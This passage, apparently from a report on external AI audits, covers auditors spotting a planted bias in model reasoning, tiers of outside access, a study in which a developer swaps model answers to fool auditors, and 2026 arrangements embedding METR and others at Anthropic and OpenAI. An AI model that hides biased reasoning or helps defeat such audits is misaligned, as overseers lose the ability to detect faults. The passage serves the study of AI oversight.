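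Auditors can also learn a lot by simply reading what a model writes. In Wang and colleagues' medical models, an auditor without internal tools did best where the model mentioned the bias in its reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Another drawback of training that makes a model's reasoning less revealing is that it makes this kind of audit harder.

### What outside auditors can see

Most of these audits require more access than outsiders usually get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, from prompting the model with minimal information about it to full access to its internals with comprehensive information. The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the fault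 behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

The outside investigation of that attack was tightly limited. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public.

An auditor also must know that the answers come from the right model. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who replaces a model's true response to a query with its response to a different query. An auditor that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it made. Access to the internal layers raised the average score to about 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The models were tiny classifiers, but the difficulty applies to any audit where the company relays the results.

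Access improved in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

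On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

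Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. METR does not have access to customer data or the model's architecture. It could test Claude's filters with seeded cases. But it presumably cannot read the real conversations that the filters blocked or let through, so it would have to rely on Anthropic for the rate of false blocks.
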